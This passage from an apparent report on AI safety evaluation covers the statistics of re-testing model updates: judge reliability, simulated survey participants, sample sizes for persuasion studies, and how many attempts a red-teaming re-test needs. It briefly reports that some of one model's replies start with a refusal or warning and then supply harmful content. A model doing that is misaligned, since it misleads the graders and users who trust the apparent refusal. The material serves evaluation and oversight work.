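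Even if the same judge is used for every version, it can miss a change in how a model fails. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that scored only the opening would have counted these replies as refusals. With such a judge, an update that made a model apologise first would look like a safety improvement.

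### Simulated participants

For persuasion, the equivalent shortcut is to have a language model play the participant. The best argument for it is a study described in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), in which GPT-4 estimated 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. That is probably good enough to separate a strong treatment from a useless one, but two versions of a model will usually differ much less in persuasiveness.

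Direct comparisons in persuasion experiments are less encouraging. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to encourage greener behaviour in three groups of about 1,200: real Americans, simulated people based on those Americans' characteristics, and invented people. The real participants' views barely moved. After adjusting for starting views, simulated participants finished about 7.5 points higher than real ones on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, and invented ones finished about 11 points higher.

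If simulated participants overstate the effect of both versions by the same 7.5 points, the difference between the versions is still correct. The comparison would be unreliable if simulated participants responded to different things from real ones, and there is some evidence that they do. Doudkin and colleagues tested four persuasive strategies, and those that left invented participants with the most pro-environmental beliefs tended to leave real people with the least pro-environmental ones (a correlation of about −0.9), though with only four strategies this could be chance.

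Better evidence comes from *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. If post-training made a model better at emotional appeals, simulated participants could easily miss most of the improvement.

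Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched 391 British participants one to one with simulated copies. Each participant read three comments on a topic, such as universal basic income, and then rated their opinion again. Five of the six main models showed no significant overall bias when given the person's starting opinion. But the copies changed their ratings more often than the people did, though by smaller amounts, and didn't reproduce people's rankings of which comments were convincing. The failure to match rankings matters because a persuasion re-test has to do something very close to choosing the more convincing of two texts. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report similarly mixed results from a survey experiment about judging accuracy. Several effects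 were in the right direction but not consistently of the right size.

The result also depends on which automated test a developer uses. Eight of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran gave reliable results, and the average rank correlation between those eight was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Part of the disagreement arose because the researchers scored refusals as zero persuasion, which lowered the average correlation by about a quarter. A developer that uses such a test should report refusals separately, or it may mistake a more cautious version for a less persuasive one. The study compared different models, so how well these tests would agree about two versions of the same model is still unknown.

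### How many people a persuasion re-test needs

The remaining option is a new sample of real people, smaller than the first. How small it can be depends on the size of the change that the developer wants to detect. By convention, researchers plan for 5% significance, which means that they will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power, which means that they will detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. For two groups of equal size,

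people per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the value from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 0.84 is the value for 80% power.

If final opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, adjusting for people's starting opinions might reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 20 points. Both figures are assumptions, and they heavily affect whether a short re-test can show that a full study is needed.

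| Difference between versions | People per group, standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 25 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 130 | 200 | 290 |
| 3.5 points | 510 | 800 | 1,150 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 2,450 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 9,800 | 14,100 |

A standard deviation of 20 points may be a little low, judging by the nearest published figure. When DiGiuseppe and Robison planned their experiment on perceived bias, a pilot study gave a standard deviation of 1.43 for the change in opinion on a five-point scale. They expected other information about the participants to explain half of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1.01. That is a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5, or 25 points out of 100. The conversion is rough because a five-point scale is coarse and their participants all held a mistaken belief that the model tried to correct. A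 standard deviation of 25 points would raise the number of participants needed to detect a 3.5-point difference from about 510 per group to about 800.

Even with the lower figure, detecting a 3.5-point difference takes about 1,020 people, because the developer has to test both versions side by side. That is about half the size of a 2,000-person study, so it saves money but not much time. Most of the time savings would come from skipping the follow-up a month later.

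Sample sizes that are adequate for other purposes are too small to show whether a full study is needed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) planned for 731 people in five groups, enough to detect a moderate difference somewhere among the five. With about 146 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two particular groups only if they differed by at least a third of a standard deviation, or 6.6 points if the standard deviation is 20. A quick trial with 100 people per version would have only about a 24% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference.

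Developers shouldn't use simulated participants to plan the sample size either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports earlier findings that simulated answers vary less than real people's. If the standard deviation was 10 points in simulated answers but 20 in real ones, the formula would give about 130 people per group for detecting a 3.5-point difference, which is only a quarter of the number needed.

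A developer that wants only a warning can run a smaller re-test, which looks only for an increase and accepts a false alarm one time in five, with the same 80% power. The multiplier then falls from 15.7 to about 5.7, and detecting a 3.5-point increase takes about 185 people per group. Over five updates that changed nothing, the developer would run one unnecessary full study on average. It would still miss one in five real 3.5-point increases.

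This arithmetic doesn't apply to discovering a new and conspicuous fault. If a fault appears in 20% of conversations and ten people each have one conversation, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will encounter it. They also have to recognise it, and somebody has to take them seriously. OpenAI's process failed at that last step in April 2025.

### How many attempts a red-teaming re-test needs

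For red-teaming, the calculation uses the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

attempts per version = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The multiplier is (1.96 + 0.84)², again for 5% significance and 80% power. Telling Fable 5's 2.72% from Fable 5.1's 8.19% takes about 270 independent attempts on each version. Detecting a smaller change, such as from 2.72% to 4%, takes far more, about 3,100 on each version.

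The number of attempts needed also depends on the kind of attack. With persuasive rewording alone, where the rates were 0.42% and 7.63%, roughly 110 attempts per version would have been enough. With adaptive search alone, where the rates were 5.02% and 8.75%, it would have taken about 720. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which kind of attack has become more effective.

A total of 270 attempts would also be too few to rule out a problem with each type of harm separately. Spread evenly over ten categories, they come to 27 each, and if all 27 failed, the true success rate could still be about 10%. Even if 300 attempts in one category all failed, the true rate could still be about 1%.

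All these figures assume independent attempts, and attempts by a few experts are not independent. One tester tends to reuse the same favourite tricks. If a trick works, ten variations on it may work too, but together they are closer to one discovery than to ten. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *m* is the number of attempts per tester and *r* measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different testers' results) to 1 (all the same). Suppose ten experts make 27 attempts each and *r* is 0.2. Their 270 attempts are then worth about 44 independent ones. Longer hours would hardly help, because with that *r* each expert can never contribute more than the equivalent of five independent attempts, or 50 for the whole panel. More experts would.

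A developer can recover some of the loss by having the same experts attack both versions, so that differences in skill partly cancel out. It should randomise which version each expert attacks first, because people get better with practice. Persuasion experiments have the same problem when people take part more than once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* allowed for differences among persuaders and among participants, and for how many conversations a participant had already had.

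### When the re-test finds no difference

Suppose a developer tests each version on 100 people and finds the new one 1 point more persuasive. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.5 to 6.5 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes gains larger than the one between the two GPT-4o versions. The developer has failed to detect a change but has not shown that there wasn't one. Google's limited extra weapons tests of Gemini 3 Pro also detected no change but did not rule one out.

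It is useful for a study to report the smallest effect it could have detected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether talking with a model shifts people's values, does this beside every result that showed no effect. It had 50 people in each of four groups. With two groups of that size, researchers have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is more than half a standard deviation, or about 11 points if the standard deviation is 20.

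An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In Pohl and colleagues' study, GPT-5-Mini's simulated opinions differed from the real ones by only 0.01 on average, the smallest bias of any model. Yet its typical error for an individual was 0.82 on a five-point scale, one of the largest. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between models and human persuaders, and the narrow interval, from −0.05 to 0.09, is good evidence against a large average difference. But about three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, so models may well have been better in some settings and worse in others. An update's effects on different subjects could cancel out in the same way.

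To show that two versions are equivalent for practical purposes, a developer has to choose a margin before the test and then show that the difference lies within it, usually by requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside the margin. With a margin of 3.5 points either way, a standard deviation of 20 and two versions that are truly equally persuasive, this takes about 560 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the developer needs only to rule out an increase in persuasiveness of 3.5 points or more, about 400 per group are enough. But if the new version is truly 1 point more persuasive, that number rises to about 790, because the true difference is then only 2.5 points below the margin.

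Choosing the margin means judging how much extra persuasion matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment to detect a 25% fall in persuasiveness, and admitted that they had "no scientific justification" for the number. A developer choosing a margin for a new model is in much the same position, and is also tempted to choose a generous one.

Red-teaming needs even more evidence. If both versions have a true attack success rate of 2.72%, showing that the new rate is less than 2 percentage points higher takes about 820 independent attempts on each. Ten experts could not supply the equivalent of that many if their results were as clustered as in the example above, though they might still find a serious new weakness on the first afternoon.
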